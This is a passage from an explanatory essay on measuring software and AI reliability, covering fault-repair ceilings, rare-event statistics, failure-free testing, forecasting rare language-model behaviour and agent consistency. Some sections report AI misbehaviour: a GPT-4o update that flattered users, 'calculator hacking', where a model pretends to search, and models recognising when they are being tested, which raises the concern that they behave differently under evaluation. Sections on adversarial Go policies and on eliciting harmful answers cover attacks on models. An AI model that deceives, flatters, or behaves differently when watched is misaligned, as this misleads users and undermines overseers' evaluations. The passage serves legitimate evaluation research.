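3. No input triggers two faults, so the rates add up.
4. Someone notices every failure, and developers repair its cause immediately and correctly.

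Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. If developers need five failures to diagnose a fault, the ceiling is five times as high. If a repair introduces a new fault, the same ceiling applies to it, with time counted from the repair. The new fault therefore makes little difference in the long run, though it can matter a great deal in the short run. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards.

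The ceiling held up fairly well against records from real products. For a telephone exchange called Tropico-R, the time between failures was sometimes more than ten times what the theory guaranteed. That time dropped again after long use, apparently because operators were installing exchanges at new sites whose settings triggered previously unseen faults. The test was weak, though, because nobody knew how many faults the exchange had, and Bishop and Bloomfield assumed a total 50% higher than the number already found.

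Their formula also gives some idea of how many faults remained in Littlewood and Strigini's program. At its 130th failure, the program had run for 70 times the average time to the next failure. Under the ceiling, that ratio can't exceed $N/e$, so if the assumptions hold, the program started with at least 190 faults, and at least 60 remained after 130 repairs.

### Faults that each user would meet once in 5,000 years

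In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published the best-known field data on rare faults, based on errors that customers reported from 1975 to 1980. According to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults in some of the large systems he studied each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. IBM could see such faults because it had so many customers. A fault that causes an error once every 5,000 years on one machine causes about one error a year across 5,000 machines.

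Ladkin describes the same figure as a third of the *reports* and concludes that testing can find only the faults behind two-thirds of a program's failures. That doesn't follow, because rare faults can make up a large share of the faults but a tiny share of the failures. Thirty faults that each strike once in 5,000 years cause one failure in about 167 years on any one machine, far fewer than a single fault that strikes once a year. For any one customer, repairing those thirty faults is hardly worth the risk of a bad repair. For a vendor with 5,000 machines in use, they cause about thirty failures a year, and the number grows with every machine sold.

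Adams's data are old but still in use because little has replaced them. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the data set tiny but one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. IBM had this information because it charged by machine usage. Most collections of fault reports omit usage, so nobody can calculate failure rates from them.

A plausible reason fault rates spread so widely is that a line deep inside a program runs only if a series of branches goes the right way. Its chance of running is therefore a product of many probabilities, and such products tend towards a *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) reports roughly this pattern in a 10,000-line program written for the European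 Space Agency. It also cites work by Robert Mullen, who found that a log-normal distribution fitted Adams's data better than the curve Adams had used. For the IBM and Stratus products that Mullen analysed, the bell curve's standard deviation was mostly around 3, so the middle two-thirds of the faults differ in rate by a factor of up to 400. Knowing this spread lowers the ceiling to about a third of $N/(et)$, but the ceiling still falls only in proportion to $1/t$, so each further nine takes ten times the total use.

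In a laboratory experiment, Phyllis Nagel and James Skrivan removed bugs one at a time from six programs and measured the failure rate after each removal. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first removal to 0.0026 after the third and 0.00077 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, fitted a straight line to the logarithms of that program's failure rates. According to this fit, each removal cuts the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value.

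Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, asked how long it would take to reduce a program's chance of failure on a ten-hour flight to one in a billion. At ten inputs a second, a flight has 360,000 inputs, so the program may fail on at most about 3 in $10^{15}$. By the fitted line, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate. But the 23rd bug causes a failure about once in $10^{14}$ inputs, so at a tenth of a second per input, finding it would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

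These figures are not reliable forecasts, because the line is extrapolated from six data points across eleven orders of magnitude. But they do show that progress can be steady per repair and still hopelessly slow per year. When each bug is four times rarer than the one before, finding the last bug takes about three-quarters of all the testing time, however many bugs there are.

### Koopman's heavy tail

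All these programs had perhaps a few hundred faults. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a driverless car on public roads faces a far larger number of rare problems. In his 2018 talk *Software Risk and Autonomy*, he compared two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once in a million miles and are each tested for a billion miles.

Suppose two cars each meet a surprise once every million miles on average, and each is tested for a billion miles. The first car can meet 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. Testers see every kind about ten times and, with luck, developers fix them all. The second car can meet 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. Testers see only about 1% of them. After developers fix every surprise the testers saw, the second car goes an average of 1.01 million miles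 between surprises instead of 1 million.

The ceiling $N/(et)$ is too high to be useful for the second car. With 100,000 faults and a billion miles, it guarantees only that surprises come no more often than once in 27,000 miles, which is far worse than the car's record before any repairs. Bishop and Bloomfield noted that in the limiting case, where a program contains infinitely many infinitely small faults, testing and repair wouldn't change its failure rate at all.

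A distribution has a *heavy tail* when rare kinds of event are so numerous that together they make up a substantial share of the total. Koopman's numbers are invented, and one of his slides puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", so his example shows that repair *can* stall like this, but not that it does on real roads. He believes it does mostly because ordinary things can combine in so many ways. His 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Any good training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but it may not include this combination.

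The argument assumes that each fix cures one kind of surprise, but a system that learns may generalise from one kind to many. In testing, the second car's developers see about 1,000 kinds of surprise. To cut the rate of surprises tenfold they must cure 90,000, so each fix would have to work for about 90 kinds, nearly all of them unseen. This is conceivable, since a car that learns to slow down for anything unfamiliar might cure thousands at once. Koopman's post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) recommends working from observed surprises to whole classes of unusual situation, and giving the car a way to detect that it has met a surprise. Such detection is hard, because learned systems tend to be overconfident on inputs they have not seen.

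### Estimating the share of failures that nobody has seen

Koopman's two cars have the same failure rate before repair, but their developers could still tell them apart because the first car's surprises keep repeating, while the second car's rarely do. The Good-Turing estimate, which also gave the lower bound on hallucinated birthdays, measures this difference by the share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once.

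Suppose a chatbot's users send in 100 failure reports. Fifty concern dates, 25 concern currency conversions, 13 concern long tables, and the other 12 each have a cause that appears only once. The chance that the next report has a new cause is about 12%. If one of the 100 reports, picked at random, had arrived last, its cause would have been new only if no other report shared it, which is true of 12 of them.

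The figure also implies a limit on what repairs can achieve. If the chatbot fails on one request in 1,000 and developers perfectly repair all fifteen known causes, it will still fail on about one request in 8,300. In Koopman's example, the first car would meet about 1,000 surprises in its billion miles, and every kind it met would almost certainly appear more than once, so the estimate is close to zero. For the second car, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be of kinds that appeared only once, so the estimate is 99%.

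This works only if failures can repeat. A developer who repairs every fault after its first failure will see each one only once, so the estimate will be 100% for both cars. The developer has to count failures over a period without repairs, or keep the old version running on the same inputs to see where it would have failed again.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose using the estimate to decide whether software is ready for release. It suits that decision better than a count of remaining faults, because ten faults in an obscure menu may affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. The estimate is an upper bound only on average, although they call it a conservative one. In their simulation with 20 equally common faults and 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true value in 53% of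 runs.

They also argue that the estimate covers faults hidden behind other faults, since users can meet the second only after getting past the first. This seems wrong if every tester's session crashes at the sign-in screen. All the reports then have the same cause, so no fault has been reported exactly once and the estimate is zero. Once developers repair the sign-in screen, users reach pages whose faults no tester has encountered. The repair also breaks the first of Bishop and Bloomfield's assumptions, because it changes how often other faults cause failures.

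Small samples also limit the estimate's accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite a guarantee that holds for any distribution. At 95% confidence, 10,000 observations put the estimate within about 5 percentage points of the truth. Getting within 0.1 points takes about 26 million observations. The error is typically smaller than the guaranteed limit, but a developer who wants to claim that new kinds of failure are very rare needs either a lot of data or further assumptions.

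Someone also has to decide what counts as a kind. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to training data by estimating how much of real use falls in situations with fewer than five examples. They report about 95% both for wristband sensors that recognise activities such as walking and for hospital admissions. The agreement is less striking than they suggest. The hospital sample had only 275 admissions, sorted by diagnosis code, so most codes were bound to have few examples. For one of the sensor data sets, they split 14 activities into 78 situations by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, and the share of use with too few examples rose because each situation had less data. But a model that treats tilted and untilted walking alike doesn't need separate examples of each. The estimate is informative only when the kinds match the differences that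 cause the model to fail, and developers usually don't know what those differences are.

### Repairing a system that learned its behaviour

A fault in a conventional program is in a particular place in the code, and a developer can often repair it without changing anything else. A fault in a neural network has no such location, because the network's behaviour on every input depends on the same large set of learned numbers, its *weights*. Developers usually repair a failure by training the network on more examples, which changes many weights at once. This undermines the $N/(et)$ ceiling, because there is no definite number of faults to use as $N$.

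The assumption that each repair works also becomes doubtful. Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported a planned fix in December. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that passed another school bus in Austin on January 12. One incident can't show whether the fix reduced the failure rate. Koopman suspects that training a single network to do the whole driving task makes bad driving behavior harder to remove, though he calls this speculation.

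Retraining can also break things that used to work, which engineers call a *regression*. Average scores hide regressions. If an update raises a model's accuracy from 90% to 92%, it may have fixed 2% of requests and broken none, or fixed 6% and broken 4%. In the second case, many users find that something they relied on has stopped working. In an early measurement, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved.

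In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI, each of several changes had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seemed to have weakened a training signal that kept flattery in check. The standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had also looked good. Inspecting the changes one at a time could not have revealed the fault, because it came from their combination.

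The conditions a model runs under can change while its weights stay the same. In August 2025 a routing error at Anthropic sent some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Only some of the misrouted requests got worse answers. Anthropic later said that its evaluations had failed to capture the decline users were reporting.

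Users also change their behaviour. Someone who finds that a coding assistant handles small repairs will start giving it large ones, so rising reliability pushes the operational profile towards harder requests. And if developers replace the model every few months, experience with the old one is only partial evidence about the new one. The $t$ in the ceiling therefore goes back towards zero at each release. Ten years of use spread over twenty models may be weaker evidence about the current model than one year of use of a single unchanged model.

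### Inputs chosen by an opponent

The rarity of a fault protects a product only while nobody is looking for the fault. Suppose a product fails on one input in a billion. If ordinary users, who are not trying to make it fail, send a million requests a day, it fails about once in three years. But an opponent who has found one of the failing inputs can send it every time, and against that opponent the product's probability of failure on demand is close to 1.

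Programs that play the board game Go are the clearest example, because they are so good on average. KataGo, the strongest freely available one, plays far better than any human and has trained on millions of games against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat it easily. The second program won by steering games into a kind of position that KataGo misjudged and that hardly ever came up in normal play. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the approach and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

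Ordinary measures of KataGo's reliability would not have revealed this weakness. Its results against people and other programs were excellent, and they accurately reflected how it performed when nobody was targeting the weakness.

Once the weakness was public, developers could try to repair it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tom Tseng and colleagues, tested three defences: adding positions of the troublesome kind to KataGo's training, training the program against a succession of new attackers, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none stopped a newly trained attacker, and most of the attacks that worked reliably were variations on the original one. The same kind of failure persisted even though the developers had found it, understood it and trained against it many times, in a game with fixed rules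 and a clear definition of losing.

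## What failure-free testing can and cannot show

When a product passes every test after a repair, the result puts an upper limit on its failure rate, but that limit is often higher than people expect.

### The rule of three

A product that fails on each request with probability $p$, independently of the others, has a $(1-p)^n$ chance of passing $n$ tests in a row. To see how bad the product could be, find the $p$ at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

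$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the *rule of three*, $n$ tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. A perfect score on 500 pass-or-fail tasks is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.6%, or 6,000 failures a day in a product that handles a million requests a day. Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and each additional nine takes ten times as many. For 99% confidence, the bound is about $4.6/n$.

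The 95% figure applies to a single run of the test, in which a product that fails on more than 0.6% of tasks has less than a 5% chance of completing all 500 without a failure. But if a developer tests twenty versions that each fail on 0.6% of tasks, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. If the developer fixes the failures and reruns the same 500 tasks, a perfect score is little evidence of how the product will perform on other tasks.

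The operators of the Sizewell B reactor planned a test of this kind for its primary protection system, which was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes the plan, which was to simulate 5,000 realistic emergencies and accept no failures. For 99% confidence, 4,603 would have been enough. Littlewood and Wright asked what should happen if the system failed in one of the simulations. The regulator would insist on a repair, and the obvious next step would be to run the same test again.

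But a developer who restarts the count after every failure will eventually pass, even if the repairs achieve nothing. A system that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands needs about 99,000 demands, on average, to produce its first clean run of 4,603. Littlewood and Wright therefore count the earlier failures too. If the first failure comes at demand 1,000, the repaired system has to complete another 5,635 demands without failure. If it comes at the end of the test, another 2,033 are enough, which they consider too lenient. They prefer to state the requirement as a forecast, such as a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands. This also takes about 4,600 clean demands at first, but after any failure the next clean run has to be longer than the original one. They give no credit for the repair, because the repaired fault may have contributed almost nothing to the failure rate.

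### One failure in a billion

Some systems have to be far more reliable than this. Butler and Finelli's target for aircraft is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. They also calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, for such a system's first failure.

| Copies running at once | Expected wait for one failure |
| --- | --- |
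| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure is also very weak evidence about a failure rate. By the rule of three, showing the required rate with 95% confidence requires testing one copy without failure for three times the average time between failures at that rate, or about 3.4 million years.

Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system handles one input a day and a computer can test each input in 0.1 seconds, the required testing time falls to 1.3 years. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that speed is no faster than real time.

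Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND did a similar calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Traffic accidents in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they are no worse, driverless cars would have to drive $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars do cause deaths at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. Minor crashes are much more frequent than deaths, so measuring their rate takes far fewer miles.

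Software-only products can accumulate test hours faster. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of expensive aircraft equipment. A developer could in principle run a million copies of a chatbot at once and accumulate 10 billion hours in just over a year. The harder problem for such products is probably finding enough realistic inputs and checking all the answers.

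### Forecasting from a clean record

An upper bound on the failure rate isn't enough to calculate how likely a product is to run for the next year without failing. A forecast also needs a *prior*, which describes how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test. Bayesian statistics then gives more weight to the failure rates that made the test results likely.

Littlewood and Strigini start from ignorance in their best-known example. If every failure probability between 0 and 1 seems equally likely (a *uniform prior*), the chance of $n$ clean tests is the average of $(1-p)^n$ over all these values, which is $1/(n+1)$. The chance of passing another $m$ tests after passing $n$ is therefore

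$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

For $m = n$, this is about one half. A product that has passed 500 tests has about an even chance of passing the next 500, and a 9% chance of passing the next 5,000. In the Sizewell example, a test with no failures gives 99% confidence that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, but only an 82% chance that it handles the next 1,000 without failing.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a failure-free test alone can't justify expecting a system to run without failure for much longer than the test lasted. Someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours without a failure and then expects it to run for a million hours without one must have been nearly that confident before the test began.

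### Evidence that a product is perfect

*Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) compares two schools of thought about what can justify confidence in software. The "statistical" school runs the software under realistic conditions and estimates its failure rate. The "perfectionist" school uses evidence from careful development, inspection and proof to estimate the probability that the software has no relevant faults.

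Bertolino and Strigini connect them through the chance of surviving $T$ uses without a failure:

$$P_{\text{surv}}(T) = P_{\text{perf}} + (1 - P_{\text{perf}}) \times P(\text{no failure in } T \mid \text{faulty}),$$

where $P_{\text{perf}}$ is the probability of perfection. The second term can't be negative, so the chance of survival is at least $P_{\text{perf}}$, however large $T$ is. An assessor who is 90% sure that a program is perfect can promise a 90% chance of no failures over any period.

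An assessor who estimates a failure rate can promise the same only if that rate is low enough for the product's whole life. The three systems in this table come from Bertolino and Strigini, and the last column uses the rule of three.

| System | Uses over its life | Failure rate for a 90% chance of no failure | Clean tests needed to show it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor protection, 30 years | 60 | 1 in 570 | 1,700 |
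| Critical system on 400 airliners, 30 years | 3.6 million | 1 in 34 million | 100 million |
| Critical system in a million cars, 10 years | 3 billion | 1 in 28 billion | 85 billion |

In each case, there must be about 28 times as many failure-free tests as lifetime uses. This is practical for the reactor because emergencies are so rare. It is completely impractical for the cars, where even a moderate belief in perfection would justify more confidence than any feasible test.

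Such a belief needs evidence of its own. Bertolino and Strigini find it plausible in two situations. The first is when a program has a very simple job, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, and has been checked a great deal. The second is when the belief concerns only one kind of failure and is backed by a proof that the program can't fail that way. Ideally, the assessor would also know how many similar programs from the same company turned out to have no faults, but Bertolino and Strigini note that nobody was collecting such statistics.

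Even someone who is 99% sure that a product is perfect should run some tests, because that belief gives no information about how likely the product is to fail if it is imperfect. The guidance system of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket was developed to very high standards but contained a fault that was certain to destroy the mission and that a single realistic test would have revealed.

### How much the prior matters

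Suppose a product passes 500 tests. The table shows what four assessors should then believe. The first has a uniform prior over the failure rate. The second gives a 1% chance that the product is perfect and spreads the other 99% uniformly over the possible failure rates. The last two think the product either is perfect or fails once in 10,000 uses.

| Belief before the test | Chance it is perfect, after the test | Chance of passing the next 500 | Chance of passing the next million |
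| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 0% | 50% | 0.05% |
| 1% perfect, otherwise uniform | 83.5% | 92% | 83.5% |
| 1% perfect, otherwise 1 in 10,000 | 1.05% | 95% | 1.05% |
| 50% perfect, otherwise 1 in 10,000 | 51% | 98% | 51% |

The second and third assessors both start with a 1% belief in perfection and see the product pass 500 tests, but the second ends at 83.5% and the third at about 1%. The second assessor's uniform prior gives only a 0.1% chance to failure rates below 1 in 1,000, although it looks neutral. Under that prior, an imperfect product would almost certainly fail at least once in 500 tests, so passing them all is strong evidence of perfection. The third assessor expects a faulty product to pass all 500 tests 95% of the time, so passing them is hardly any evidence. AI products often have faults that rarely cause failures, so the third assessor's assumption is much closer to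 the truth for them.

Most people can't state a full prior. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, therefore asked what follows from a single statement, such as "I am 99% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000". They look for the worst prior that fits it. Before any testing, this prior puts 99% of the belief at exactly 1 in 2,000 and 1% on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

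$$0.99 \times 0.0005 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.0105.$$

Nearly all of this comes from the 1% of doubt. A short test helps a lot because a very bad system would soon fail. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst case falls to 0.000573. But it never falls below 0.0005, however long the test continues, because the assessor hasn't ruled out that the true value is exactly 1 in 2,000.

Bishop and colleagues then let the assessor add some belief in perfection, which can make the worst-case failure probability much lower. If the assessor is also 50% sure that the system is perfect, their formula gives a failure probability of about 1 in 300,000 after 10,000 clean demands. This is too optimistic because the formula assumes that the worst prior puts the assessor's 49% belief in an imperfect but acceptable system at a failure probability of 1 in 2,000. Such a system would almost certainly have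 failed by then. A prior that puts the 49% at about 1 in 7,800 also fits everything the assessor said, and it gives a failure probability of about 1 in 36,000. If the 49% is instead at one in a billion, the 10,000 clean demands raise the belief in perfection only from 50% to 50.5%.

An assessor who wants to learn about perfection from testing has to say how often the system would fail if it weren't perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) require this in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*. They ask the assessor for a few partial beliefs, discard priors that seem generally unreasonable, and use the most conservative of those that remain. They thought the resulting probabilities of perfection could be useful, but did not claim that their example numbers were realistic. The method is for systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect", and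 it would be hard to argue that a large language model is one.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers may test a language model on thousands of queries before users send it billions. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent at this scale.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a test with no failures. A model chooses its words partly by chance, so a query that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one on another try. The paper calls the chance of the harmful answer the query's *elicitation probability*. A test can yield hundreds of these probabilities even if the model never fails, and the highest ones show how close it came to failing.

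To extrapolate, they use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For many kinds of data, these largest values follow one of three standard curves, whatever the rest of the data looks like. Jones and colleagues assume one of the three, the Gumbel curve, for the score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, where $p$ is the elicitation probability. If one query in $n$ scores above $\psi_n$, then for large $n$

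$$\ln(1/n) \approx a\psi_n + b.$$

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to a larger $n$, and turn the score back into a probability. In the following made-up example, $-\ln p$ falls by a third each time the number of queries rises tenfold.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
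| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), so some forecasts were probably wrong by a factor of thousands. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the scores.

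The method did better at forecasting what share of queries would exceed a given elicitation probability when almost none had in the test. Its forecasts were then off by a factor of about six on average, compared with thousands for the simpler method.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a developer can compute directly, but real harmful answers can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword that indicated harm. The highest probabilities still roughly followed the straight line.

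The method's largest forecast covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, but real use can be millions of times larger. The test queries also came from the same source as the later ones, whereas real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail. And ten data points can't show whether the curve changes further out. If one query in a million uses a trick that always works, like the strategy that beat KataGo, a test of a thousand queries probably won't reveal it.

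### Measuring rare failures with fewer tests

People trying to break a model can often find a rare failure quickly. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure is different from estimating its probability. Several methods from 2026 search for failures, then correct for the search when estimating how probable those failures are.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes 10 million samples. They were able to use fewer samples because failures cluster. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In another, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite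 involved the number 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

The program learns which values cause failures and tests those more often, but gives each such failure less weight. If it picks 2/7 ten times as often as ordinary sampling would, each failure with 2/7 counts as a tenth of a failure. In the best case, this gave the same precision with 1/156 as many runs, though most savings were far smaller and some were close to zero. The method also revealed differences that are hard to see in ordinary scores. On one problem, three models all scored above 99.9%, but the worst failed 2.4 times as often as the best.

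This works only if the search finds the important clusters. When Kim and colleagues saw no failures in a million runs, they could only report that the rate was below 0.00053%. (The bound is higher than the rule of three gives because they used a stricter confidence level.)

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often rare behaviour occurs by working in stages. Suppose one prompt in ten makes a model write more than 1,000 words, one in ten of those makes it write more than 5,000, and one in ten of those more than 20,000. The chance of an answer of more than 20,000 words is then $0.1^3$, or 1 in 1,000. Each stage is easy to measure because it starts from prompts that passed the previous one. With as few as 200 runs, this method could estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely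 long answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does something similar within an answer, by devoting more computation to unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event.

Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts from random numbers, and the results vary a lot with the generation method. They say their figures are for comparing models and do not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

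### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried a more direct approach, using real conversations as the test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an older model, removed its last answer from each and had the new model write a replacement. Another model then checked the new answers for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. After the release, they compared the forecasts from this test with how the new model actually behaved.

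According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

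The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the test and live systems, which they think they can fix.

OpenAI estimates that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A product that handles a million messages a day could therefore have up to five failures a day that the method would not reliably detect.

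### When a clean record can be trusted

All these methods assume that the test inputs match the product's operational profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, so a test with the wrong mix of the two would give a misleading score. In one experiment that the paper cites, changing only the format of the prompts changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

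Unlike reactors, language models can sometimes recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running more tests of the same kind doesn't bring the results any closer to its behaviour in real use.

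The tests also have to be independent. Suppose a benchmark's 500 tasks are 50 problems in ten versions each, and a model always gets all ten versions of a problem right or all ten wrong. The benchmark then provides only 50 independent tests, and a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of 6%.

Someone also has to recognise the failures. If a judge misses half of them, 500 tests with no reported failures give an upper bound of 1.2% on the failure rate, twice the bound for a judge who misses none. Professional annotators missed far more than half of the errors in the translation experiment by Popov and colleagues. False alarms matter more as products improve. If a product fails once in 100,000 answers and the judge wrongly rejects one good answer in 10,000, about ten of every eleven reported failures are false. Using several AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and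 Zhao notes that agreement between judges can't reveal a bias they share.

Finally, the product must not change after the test. For a chatbot, the product includes the instructions, filters and search tools as well as the model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given bad behaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, though changes to the instructions may explain part of this.

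Zhao recommends stating these conditions in the claim. In his example, a company accepts one version of a customer-support chatbot, for billing disputes only and for a limited time, if it can show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure. The company would need 119 independent conversations without a serious failure. It would also have to reassess the chatbot after any change beyond the limits in the claim.

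## How reliable AI agents are over repeated runs and long tasks

An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or an airline's booking system, so it can carry out tasks with many steps. Users often need an agent to succeed at the same kind of task every day, and one bad step out of fifty can ruin the result. An average success rate on a set of tasks gives little information about how consistently an agent succeeds on repeated runs or how often a bad step ruins a long task.

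### Two agents with the same score

Suppose a company tests two agents on 100 tasks and both score 90%. The *steady* agent always fails the same ten tasks and completes the rest. The *erratic* agent has a 10% chance of failing any task on any run. The company can identify the ten tasks the steady agent fails and give them to a person. It can't do this with the erratic agent, which may fail a task today that it completed yesterday.

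To tell the agents apart, the company has to run each task several times. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs of a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If runs of a task succeed independently with probability $p$, then for that task

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k.$$

Averaging over the tasks gives the agent's overall figure.

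| Runs per task | Steady agent, pass@k and pass^k | Erratic agent, pass@k | Erratic agent, pass^k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | practically 100% | 35% |
| 50 | 90% | practically 100% | 0.5% |

Pass@k is the right measure when something, such as a proof checker, can pick out a successful run, and pass^k is the right measure when every run affects a customer. A developer could truthfully advertise the erratic agent with either its pass@k of 99.999% or its pass^k of 59%, so a buyer needs to know which measure a figure refers to.

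Testers estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but squaring overestimates pass^2 slightly on average.

In 2024, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer requests, and pass^k, which measures how likely an agent is to complete the same task in all k attempts. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks. On the retail tasks, its pass^8 was below 25%.

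AI agents are partly consistent when they repeat a task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has published data from repeated runs of many agents on the same software tasks. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of these data by Nguyen and Fithian. In 83% of cases, an agent either succeeded every time it attempted a given task or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Many of the failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, which a company could in principle learn to avoid.

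### Twelve measures of reliability

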